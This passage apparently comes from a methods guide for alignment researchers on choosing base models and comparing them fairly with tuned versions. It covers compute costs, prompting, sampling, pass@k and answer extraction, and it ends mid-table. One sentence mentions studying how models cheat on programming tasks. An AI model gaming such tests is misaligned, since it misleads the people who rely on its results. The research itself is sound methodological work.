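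Two less familiar releases may suit particular studies. dlab-spp's *vanilla 3b base* is a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers offer as a baseline without any safety intervention in pretraining. It has an instruct counterpart, but it was trained on only about 500 billion tokens, a twelfth as many as Olmo 3 7B. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model from the chipmaker AMD, with public training code, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage.

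A model family with several sizes lets a researcher test whether an effect depends on scale, but the models rarely differ only in size. For OLMo 2, Ai2 averaged the weights of several midtraining runs at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters but used a single run at 1 billion. In the reinforcement learning stage, it used PPO for the 7B and 13B models and GRPO for the 1B and 32B models. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia sizes on the same data in the same order, so Pythia is better for isolating the effect of size.

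The Apache 2.0 licence lets researchers modify a model and publish the modified version, which others need to repeat the experiment. The European Open Source AI Index lists this licence for both the base and tuned versions of SmolLM3. Gemma 3 is released under Google's own terms, which restrict some uses and also apply to models made from it.

Memory depends mostly on the number of parameters. At the usual 16 bits, each billion parameters takes 2 GB, and running the model needs perhaps a fifth more. Fine-tuning every parameter takes at least 16 GB per billion, because the training program also stores gradients and running averages. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights W and training two small matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

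W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, B is 4,096 × 64 and A is 64 × 4,096, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Using LoRA throughout a 7-billion-parameter model makes about 2% of the parameters trainable. At 16 bytes each, they add about 0.3 GB per billion parameters of the full model. Allowing another 1 GB per billion for intermediate results brings the total to roughly 3.3 GB per billion, the figure used for the last column below. Long texts or large batches need more.

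| Base model | Other sizes | Training data | Public checkpoints | Licence | Inference | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 7B, 13B, 32B | Published | Every stage | Apache 2.0 | 4 GB | 5 GB |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32B | Published | Every stage | Apache 2.0 | 17 GB | 23 GB |
| SmolLM3 3B | None | Public datasets | Every stage | Apache 2.0 | 7 GB | 10 GB |
| Pythia 1.4B | 70M to 12B | Documented | Pretraining only | Apache 2.0 | 3 GB | 5 GB |
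| Qwen3 4B | 0.6B to 14B | Not published | Base and final | Apache 2.0 | 10 GB | 13 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1B, 12B, 27B | Not published | Base and final | Gemma terms | 10 GB | 13 GB |
| Ministral 3 3B | 8B, 14B | Not published | Base, instruct, reasoning | Apache 2.0 | 7 GB | 10 GB |
| Trinity Nano 6B | 26B, 398B | Described | Base and chat | Apache 2.0 | 14 GB | 20 GB |

OLMo 2 1B has about 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, and the table's figures reflect that count. Trinity Nano uses about 1 billion of its 6 billion parameters for each token, but all 6 billion have to fit in memory.

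OLMo 2 is probably the best default for a study of alignment training, because it is the only model family in the table that has four sizes as well as public data and checkpoints from every stage. Its main drawback is its context window of 4,096 tokens, which is too short for long reasoning, while Olmo 3 has a window of 65,536. Ai2 announced no newer Olmo base model between August and November 2026.

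Choosing an open model can mean accepting weaker performance on some tasks. Another model card, Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, reports mathematics scores of 67.2 for Qwen3 8B, 54.7 for Olmo 3 7B and 41.7 for OLMo 2 7B. The gap is wider on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they score 71.7, 49.1 and 16.3. But all three score between 71 and 73 on a group of reading and general knowledge tests. A researcher studying honesty about everyday facts therefore loses little by choosing OLMo 2, while one studying how models cheat on programming tasks may need Qwen.

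### What an experiment costs

The amount of computation in ordinary training is approximately

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For OLMo 2 1B, with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, this gives 0.36 × 10²³, very close to the 0.35 × 10²³ on Ai2's model card. (Using the 1 billion in the model's name would give 0.24 × 10²³.)

Suppose a researcher wants to train this model on 100 million tokens of special documents and then on 100 million tokens of instruction data. An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and 40% of that is a fair assumption for real training. One run then takes

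(6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁸) / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 1.25 hours

or $3.75 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Training a treated model and a matched control three times each, with different random seeds, would cost $22.50. The same six runs would cost about $110 with OLMo 2 7B, though each would need at least two GPUs to have enough memory.

As a check, the same assumptions give about $47,000 for each of the models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch, which cost about $35,000 each. The estimate is therefore the right order of magnitude and perhaps a little high.

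The formula greatly underestimates the time needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write its own training examples one token at a time. Baines and colleagues trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model this way on programming problems. The run took 64 steps of about 80 minutes each on eight H200 GPUs, or roughly 680 GPU-hours. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, the formula would have predicted about 11 hours on H100s, which are no faster at this kind of arithmetic. Anyone planning such a study should time a few steps before setting a budget.

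### When a small model gives the wrong answer

The experiments by Baines and colleagues illustrate how a cheap pilot can mislead. Their models play a clerk who assigns crews to trading trips in an invented world. A set of rules called the Charter determines which crew to assign based on skills and recent work, regardless of price. The researchers midtrained some models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches lead to the same choice, and tested them on assignments in which the approaches lead to different choices.

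The matched control had the same number of midtraining tokens as the treated models, but all of them came from Dolmino, OLMo's ordinary midtraining mix. The treated models got half their tokens from the special documents and half from Dolmino. Because the control was not trained on documents about the invented world, a treated model might do better simply because it is more familiar with that world. The models trained on documents about cheap crews help test for this, since they are equally familiar with it.

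The table gives the percentage of conflicting cases in which each model followed the Charter.

| Model | Midtraining tokens | Charter documents | Control | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65 | 22 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62 | 26 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75 | 43 | 32 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90 | 37 | 53 |

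Training on 50 million tokens of the documents produced a gain of 43 points in Gemma 3 12B but made no difference to Gemma 3 4B, and neither did 1 or 5 million tokens. A researcher who tried only the 4B model would have concluded that the documents have no effect. Familiarity with the invented world can't explain the 12B model's gain, because the 12B model trained on documents about cheap crews followed the Charter in only 12% of cases, 10 points less often than the control.

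When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on examples in which the clerk chose the Charter's crew over a cheaper one, the model chose the Charter's crew in 94 to 96% of cases. It could learn the behaviour from direct examples but did not pick up the motive from documents. Checking that the behaviour was measurable would therefore not have prevented the false negative.

The differences among the larger models are harder to interpret. The rate for the Gemma 3 27B controls ranged from 26% to 43% across four amounts of unrelated text, and most results come from a single training run. With that much variation, the 43-point gain at 12B and the 36-point gain at 27B are not meaningfully different.

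Model size may also affect how far a lesson generalises. Five of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in both the documents and the fine-tuning examples, and two appeared only in the documents. For this test, the fine-tuning examples always followed the Charter, even when it was more expensive. On the two undemonstrated clauses, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B, although both models had fully learned the five demonstrated clauses. GLM-4.5-Air comes from a different developer and uses only about 12 billion parameters for each token, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

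A smaller model would have been enough to show that a few fine-tuning examples favouring profit can undo the midtraining, and would have needed much less compute. With 2% of such examples, compliance fell to 9% in Gemma 3 12B and 5% in Gemma 3 27B, much as it did in GLM-4.5-Air. These comparisons use the largest dose that all the treatments shared for each model. Small models were more reliable here for finding weaknesses than for ruling out an effect, though it would be too strong to call them reliable for finding weaknesses in general.

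### A different family can give a different result

Wu and colleagues examined several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, most of them based on experiments with Qwen models on mathematics problems. One was that training on a single problem works almost as well as training on thousands. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH-500 and on "Operation", a set of puzzles that define new arithmetic operations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

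| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| One selected problem | 65.2 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Full training set | 71.0 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 |

On mathematics, training on one problem gave Qwen 81% of the gain from the full training set but made Llama slightly worse. Training with random rewards had similar results. But training on one problem did help Llama on Operation, where it was already strong. Wu and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts work when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k, and mainly draw out abilities it already has. On a set of logic puzzles that both models almost always failed before training, training on one problem barely helped either model, although full training raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%.

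Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. Given the first 80% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly 40% of the time and Llama 18% of the time. Neither model could do this for any of the Operation puzzles, but both still improved on them, so memorisation isn't necessary for the effect.

More seriously, Wu and colleagues compared a Qwen base model with a Llama assistant. The base model may have gained just by learning to format its answers, which the assistant could already do. When they rewarded only the format of the answer, Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose by 14.5 points, almost half its gain from full training, while Llama's fell by 1.0. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model family from that of training stage. The Operation results support their explanation better, because they show an assistant improving too, but two models are not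 enough to establish how high pass@k has to be.

Model families also respond differently to methods that don't change the weights. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, steered two small base models by adjusting their word choices during generation, and scored the results with a reward model on 100 prompts per test. Qwen3 1.7B gained more on harmlessness (22.7 points, against 17.4 for Llama 3.2 1B), but Llama gained more on helpfulness (9.4 points, against 3.7 for Qwen). An earlier steering method, ARGS, lowered helpfulness by 11.4 points in Qwen and only 0.1 in Llama, so a study that tested ARGS only on Llama would have missed the serious harm to helpfulness seen in Qwen.

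Researchers often pick a model because others use it, and they can miss a better one. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 starting models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. More than half of the top 30 entries on a popular leaderboard had started from Llama 3 models, but in each of the study's three size groups, the best alternative beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. Some of that may be due to size, since the groups were broad enough to compare an 8-billion-parameter model with one of 9 or 10 billion. They tuned the learning rate for each model separately, so the differences don't simply reflect which models suited a particular learning rate.

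All 40 were chat models, although the paper calls them base models. In a separate comparison, a reward model made from the real base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 72.9, while one made from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint in the same lineage scored 84.2, or 15.5% more. Choosing a different checkpoint therefore made at least as much difference as choosing a different family. Using a checkpoint from after the later alignment stages lowered the score by 3 to 5%.

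General benchmarks are only a rough guide to choosing a base model. Many correlated at 0.8 or higher with the quality of the resulting reward model, but they were much worse at identifying the few best base models. It is better to shortlist candidates by benchmark scores and then run a small version of the experiment on each.

### Scaling up in three steps

These results suggest a simple rule: pilot on one small model, repeat the experiment on a second family, then check one larger size.

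The pilot needs a treated model, a matched control and a third model trained directly on examples of the behaviour. Baines and colleagues recommend a quicker test first: training a public instruct model on the special documents to see whether anything happens. They skipped this at first and wasted staff and GPU time. They also adjusted the prices in their task until the control chose about evenly between the two approaches, which left room for a change in either direction.

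The project should stop at the pilot if the third model doesn't show the behaviour, because the test or the model is then unsuitable. If the third model does show it, but the treated model differs from the control by no more than the controls differ among themselves, the project should try once more with a larger model. Stopping after the first failure would have missed the effect that appeared between Gemma 3 4B and 12B. A treated model and a control would cost about $36 with OLMo 2 7B. If the second attempt also fails, the project should end.

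The second family should have a different developer and different training data. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used OLMo 2 7B for its main experiments and repeated them on two Pythia models to check that the findings were not specific to OLMo. For a study of alignment training, SmolLM3 would be a better second model than Pythia because it has post-training checkpoints. Before training, the researcher should compare the two models' pass@k or their scores on the behaviour itself. If the models start at similar levels and the effect disappears or reverses in the second, the researcher should end the project and report the effect as a finding about the first family only. If the second model starts much lower, the failure to replicate is ambiguous, and it makes sense to try a third model closer in ability to the first.

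The larger model should belong to the same family as the pilot, so that little besides size changes. Going from OLMo 2 1B to 32B would cost about $160 for one treated model and one control. If the gain shrinks until it is no larger than the variation between controls, the project should stop, since there would be no reason to expect the effect in still larger models. Even if the gain persists, two sizes are too few to predict what happens in models many times bigger. All three steps, including six runs each on OLMo 2 1B and SmolLM3 and the extra attempt at 7B, would cost under $300 in GPU time, apart from testing and failed runs. That is low enough to make it hard to justify publishing a result from a single small model.

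## Prompting and sampling the base model fairly

Even a well-chosen base model can fail a test because it does not treat the test item as a question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models typically respond to an instruction by repeating it, making up more questions, adding background, or answering in a way people find unhelpful. Most of these responses score as failures, although only the last is an attempt to answer. A researcher can fix the problem by putting text around the question, but too much of it makes the base model behave like an assistant before the comparison begins.

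### From a bare question to an assistant prompt

The table shows what a researcher can add to the question "How long should I boil an egg?", ordered from least to most help, and how a base model might respond in each case.

| Layout | Text around the question | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | More questions, as on a cooking forum |
| Question and answer | "Question" before it, "Answer" after it | A time in minutes, then a new question |
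| Chat template | The family's markers for user and assistant turns | An answer if the model trained on the markers, otherwise repetition or nonsense |
| Few-shot | Several answered questions in the same layout | An answer about as long as the examples |
| Assistant prompt | Sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant | A full reply, perhaps with tips on peeling |

Adding guidance to the prompt doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on the competition problems of MATH-500 with four different prompts. One of them, the R1 prompt from the company DeepSeek, describes an assistant that reasons before answering and puts tags around each part. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

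| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| R1 prompt | 21.2 | 0.0 |

Both Qwen models did best with the bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question would match the format of their training data. The R1 prompt, however, made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer, so no single layout is fair to every model family.

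Suppose that reinforcement learning brings the 7B model to 75%. The gain is 6 points if the base model was tested with the bare question and 75 points if it was tested with the R1 prompt. Liu and colleagues found that a badly matched template can destroy a model's ability to reason, which training then rebuilds, so most of the 75-point gain would come from recovering that ability.

Few-shot examples show a base model how long an answer should be and where it should end, but they can also reveal the content of a test. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) found that examples from TruthfulQA raised scores on it much more than a general assistant prompt did. Examples for a base model should show the answer format without demonstrating the behaviour under study.

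### Prompts in place of training

The general prompt in that study was an early baseline for alignment. Two of the Anthropic researchers wrote fourteen conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before building any tests. The assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never has to refuse a dangerous request. Models of up to 52 billion parameters then chose between better and worse replies in about 200 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The prompt raised their scores, including on harmlessness, which none of the conversations demonstrated.

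The long prompt also lowered the smaller models' scores on programming tests, though it raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A lab that follows the advice to start with a small model should therefore check that a long prompt isn't making its base model look weaker than it is.

Askell and colleagues also had people compare the models in conversation, but left out the raw base models, which would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or marked the end of a reply. The closest substitute was a model prompted with a single example conversation, which seemed to do worse than one prompted with all fourteen. Lin and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues used a similar prompt of fourteen examples in their RLHF process in 2022.

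To find a prompt for GPT-3, two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour with the model and submitted their two best prefixes. They chose the prefix that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose their SFT checkpoint, so the baseline and the tuned model went through similar selection. But two hours is a short search, and a better prefix might have lowered InstructGPT's 71% win rate.

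By 2023 a prompt could match alignment training on some tests. Lin and colleagues designed URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that describes a good assistant and gives three example answers. One lists sources of renewable energy, one takes the role of a detective, and one responds to a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. OpenAI's models rated replies to 1,000 instructions for safety and five other qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

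| Model and prompt | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Base, simple template | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base, plain examples | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Base, examples retrieved for each question | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Chat model | 5.00 | 4.47 |

The chat model scores 1.57 points higher than the base model with the simple template and 0.14 points higher than the base model with URIAL. Nearly all of the 0.14 comes from safety, since the two models average 4.36 and 4.34 on the other five qualities. With Mistral 7B, the base model with URIAL scored 4.63 and the official instruct version 4.44.

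Plain examples added only 0.28 points to the simple template, so most of URIAL's benefit comes from the style of its answers and its description of the assistant. Lin and colleagues modelled the style on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and adapted the description from Llama 2 chat's system prompt. URIAL therefore requires no training, but it draws on the alignment training of other models. The raters might also have favoured a style like their own. However, people who compared pairs of answers agreed with the raters 87.8% of the time.

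Lin and colleagues had reason to expect a prompt to work. They gave base models the replies of their aligned versions one token at a time, and at 77.7% of positions the base model's top choice was the token the aligned model had chosen. But each prediction followed the aligned model's own earlier words, which help the base model a great deal, so the figure doesn't show that a base model would write 77.7% of the reply unaided. Lin and colleagues still recommend training for mathematics, programming and agents.

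*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that changing just the first word of a base model's response can improve its reasoning. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", while its base model often starts calculating immediately. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered a substantial part of the gain from training, though a large gap remained.

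### When the prompt supplies the behaviour

The system prompt from the assistant Vicuna raised Pythia 12B's refusal rate from 13% to 100%, although it doesn't mention danger or refusal. It only describes an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" to a curious user. The 87-point rise is about twice the average increase from post-training in the 2024 refusal study. Pythia had presumably learned from ordinary text that polite assistants refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt about a criminal's henchman might have had the opposite effect.

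Many of these refusals were claims of incompetence, so the prompt may have made Pythia generally unhelpful rather than cautious. The refusal team removed Vicuna's system prompt when testing the base model LLaMA 1, to keep the model from learning too much from the prompt. This shows the base model's behavior more accurately, but if Vicuna kept its system prompt, the measured gain includes the prompt's effect.

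A prompted base model is still unaligned in the sense used so far, because it has had no alignment training. It may nevertheless behave much like an aligned one. Askell and colleagues showed how thin the line can be with a method called context distillation, in which a copy of the model learns to predict text without the prompt as the original does with it:

loss = KL(p_original(X | C) ‖ p_copy(X))

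where C is the prompt, X is other text, and KL is the divergence used earlier to compare base and aligned models. People preferred the prompted original to the copy only about 53% of the time. The copy has been trained to act as an assistant and the original has not, although users could barely tell them apart.

An assistant prompt is still suitable for testing whether training achieved more than a prompt could. For a claim about what pretraining alone produces, the prompt should label the speakers without describing their character, especially in studies of refusal, honesty or sycophancy.

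### Temperature, length and stopping

Sampling settings can also favour one model. Temperature, T, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens:

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the first rises to 94% at T = 0.5 and falls to 67% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

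Using the same temperature for both models can be unfair. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that a base model's scores dropped at temperatures above 1.0 because its text became less coherent, while its RL-trained version's scores stayed fairly stable. They chose 0.6, where both models did about their best. At 1.2, some of the trained model's lead would have come from the temperature. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that mathematical reasoning scores are also highly sensitive to random seeds, prompt format and even hardware, so one run per model is not enough.

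Base models often keep writing after they have answered the question. A model may answer a question about eggs correctly and then write and answer one about rice, and a scoring program that reads the last answer will mark it wrong. The usual remedy is a stop rule, which ends the output when the model starts a new turn. Askell and colleagues ended it at the label that introduced the human speaker. In a question-and-answer layout, the rule should look for "Question" only at the start of a line, because the word could also appear inside a good answer.

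A length limit is a poor substitute for a stop rule. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) allowed up to 2,048 new tokens, and almost all outputs from the base model Qwen2.5 1.5B reached that limit. Lyu's scoring program could not parse enough of them to include the model in the main result. But a very short limit could cut off a trained model that reasons at length. Researchers should give both models the same generous limit and report how often each one reaches it.

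### Incoherent outputs

Dropping a base model's incoherent outputs before comparing it with the aligned model leaves a selected sample, because a base model is more likely to produce nonsense on some questions than on others. If it produces nonsense mostly on hard questions, it is then scored on an easier test than the aligned model.

On an ability test, the simple solution, which Lyu uses, is to count any output without a readable answer as wrong for either model and to drop no items. Otherwise, skipping hard questions could raise a model's measured accuracy.

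Tests of behaviour are more difficult, because nonsense is neither harmful nor a refusal. Suppose a base model responds to 100 dangerous requests with 15 harmful answers, 45 safe ones and 40 pieces of nonsense. Its harm rate is 25% among the coherent outputs and 15% among all of them. What it would have done had it stayed coherent every time could be anywhere between

15 / 100 = 15% and (15 + 40) / 100 = 55%

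A safety-trained model with a harm rate of 20% and no nonsense could therefore be safer or more dangerous than this base model. Researchers should report all three categories and look for a prompt that reduces the nonsense. Resampling until the output makes sense doesn't solve the problem, because it selects outputs in the same way and gives the base model extra attempts.

### Pass@k and the chance of one success

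One attempt per question may hide what a base model can do, particularly if it often misreads the task. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives it more opportunities. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. The true p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. For 2 successes in 16 attempts it gives a pass@8 of 66%, compared with 77% from the counting formula used earlier to choose a small model.

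Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose that on a test with two problems, the base model solves each 10% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The trained model scores higher at k = 1, but the base model scores higher once k reaches 7, because it can solve both problems given enough attempts.

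| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using the same prompt for both. They gave the base models no few-shot examples, in case the examples affected their reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's scores on 821 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH-500 over the course of training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

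| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps of RLVR, pass@1 on Omni-MATH had more than doubled, but pass@256 had barely changed. After 450 steps, pass@256 was 5.2 points below the base model's, or about 43 fewer problems solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at what its base model can already do but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

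The table better supports the claim that the base model catches up with the trained models than the claim that it overtakes them. Models trained with six reinforcement learning methods all scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at pass@256. The lack of few-shot examples also makes pass@1 hard to interpret. Yue and colleagues say that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, so part of the trained models' gain in pass@1 may come from learning the format.

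### Replies to the pass@k result

Yue and colleagues were runners-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and their result drew many replies.

One objection to allowing many attempts is that a model will eventually guess the answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with 30 possible answers, on which the base model reaches a perfect score with 8,192 attempts. Random guessing would succeed 99% of the time within 128 attempts. Answers on AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would succeed 64% of the time within the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed.

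Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that base models might reach correct answers by guessing. They removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and found a similar trend in the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics test. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is almost impossible, although those experiments started from models that had already been post-trained. Guessing probably inflates some of the base models' scores without explaining the whole result.

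The result also varies with model size and sampling settings. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every k tested. Sampling with more randomness also improved the trained models' pass@k at large k. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind. The loss of variety therefore seems to explain only part of the decline.

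Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@256 is a side effect of training for too long on problems the model can already solve. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated p is 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

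Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. Neither change is certain for any single problem, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A fall in the overall score therefore doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new.

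The order of training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reproduces the drop in pass@k at large k when reinforcement learning follows SFT, but finds that the effect depends on the training pipeline. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can help a model with problems it always fails, from which it learns nothing under standard RLVR.

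Tool use may be another exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information, including for questions whose second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the starting model 77, and the gap had widened as the number of attempts grew. But the trained model solved only five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that it solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The starting model was also an assistant, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, not a true base model.

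The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved, but the evidence suggests that the standard methods of 2025 mostly made small models more reliable at mathematics they could already sometimes do. It doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning, since other training methods gave different results and most of the models were small.

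Pass@k helps interpret a low pass@1 when choosing a baseline. If the base model catches up within a few attempts, it had the ability but was unreliable. If it needs hundreds, the practical difference is large whatever the explanation, because users can rarely pick the correct answer out of 256. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues warn in *Don't Pass@k* that the measure often gives unstable rankings with few samples, and recommend estimating each model's success rate with a range of uncertainty.

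### A protocol for a fair comparison

The researcher should set aside some items, say 100, and use them only for choosing prompts and settings. Choosing these on the test items inflates the score. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 100 items will typically be off by about 5 points. If the errors of ten equally good prompts were independent, the highest-scoring one would look almost 8 points better than it is. In practice the prompts will tend to fail on the same items, so the inflation will be smaller.

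Researchers should try as many prompts on the tuned model as on the base model, test both over the same range of temperatures and spend the same amount of time on each. The best prompt may differ between the two, as the Qwen results suggest. Running each model with the other's best prompt as well will show how much of the gain depends on the choice of prompt.

For an ability test, the researcher can pick the prompt with the highest accuracy on the reserved items. In a study of refusals or honesty, picking the highest-scoring prompt would make the base model look as aligned as possible, so it is better to pick the prompt that most often gets a relevant answer, whether good or bad. Liu and colleagues used a similar test by having a language model judge whether each response tried to answer the question, regardless of quality.

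The final report should give the base model's raw and prompted scores next to the tuned model's score, along with the full prompts, temperature, length limit, stop rule and share of incoherent outputs.

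## Scoring both models by the same rule

Before anyone can compute a gain, a program called an answer extractor usually has to find the answer in each model's text. If training changes where a model writes its answers, the extractor can find them more reliably and raise the score even though the answers are no better.

### One answer in two places

Lyu gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One question asks for the average speed of a girl who runs 100 meters. The base model Qwen2.5 7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version of the model trained with RLVR on mathematics ends with the letter B inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

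Lyu had both models answer 500 ARC-Challenge questions and scored the stored outputs twice, once with an extractor h that reads only boxes and once with an extractor ω that also reads answers stated in the text. The two sets of scores give

reported gain = score(tuned, h) − score(base, h)

fixed gain = score(tuned, ω) − score(base, ω)

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

The reported gain was 30.6 points and the fixed gain 9.8, so the format gain was 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Each extractor ran the same code on both models, but the comparison is still unfair if the code can extract answers from one model's output and not the other's.

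Lyu's ω looks for a letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", then on a line by itself, and finally after "option" or "choice". Lyu repeated the test on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, using ARC-Challenge and two versions of MMLU, two prompts, and extractors copied from public code. To be included, a comparison needed a clearly positive reported gain, and ω had to find answers in at least half of each model's outputs and about equally often in both. In the 46 comparisons that qualified, the average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed gain was 4.0. The pooled share is

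format share = Σ format gains / Σ reported gains = 82%

Adding up the gains before dividing keeps a comparison with a tiny reported gain from dominating the result. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

The format gain arises because the trained models box their answers more often. Among outputs with an answer that ω could read, 27% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. On two sets of mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of their answers, and the box-only extractors produced almost no format gain. The trained models seem to have carried the habit of boxing answers from mathematics into other subjects, although Lyu can't say whether the subject or the multiple-choice format matters more.

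The same problem could affect at least 13 of 17 published results on similar tests, because those results came from answers that a program had extracted from text. But this doesn't show that 82% of any published gain is format gain, since Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts and chose which extractors to apply to which tests.

### Checking the second extractor

The 82% depends on an extractor that Lyu wrote. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model wrote each response, and a third resolved their disagreements. By their readings, the format share was 77%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 85%. When the extractor found a letter, they found the same one 98.6% of the time. No person has checked the responses, but finding a stated letter is a simple task for a language model, so the result is probably sound.

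ω seems to have understated the format gain on the original 500 questions. The table shows the gain measured with each extractor on the same outputs.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
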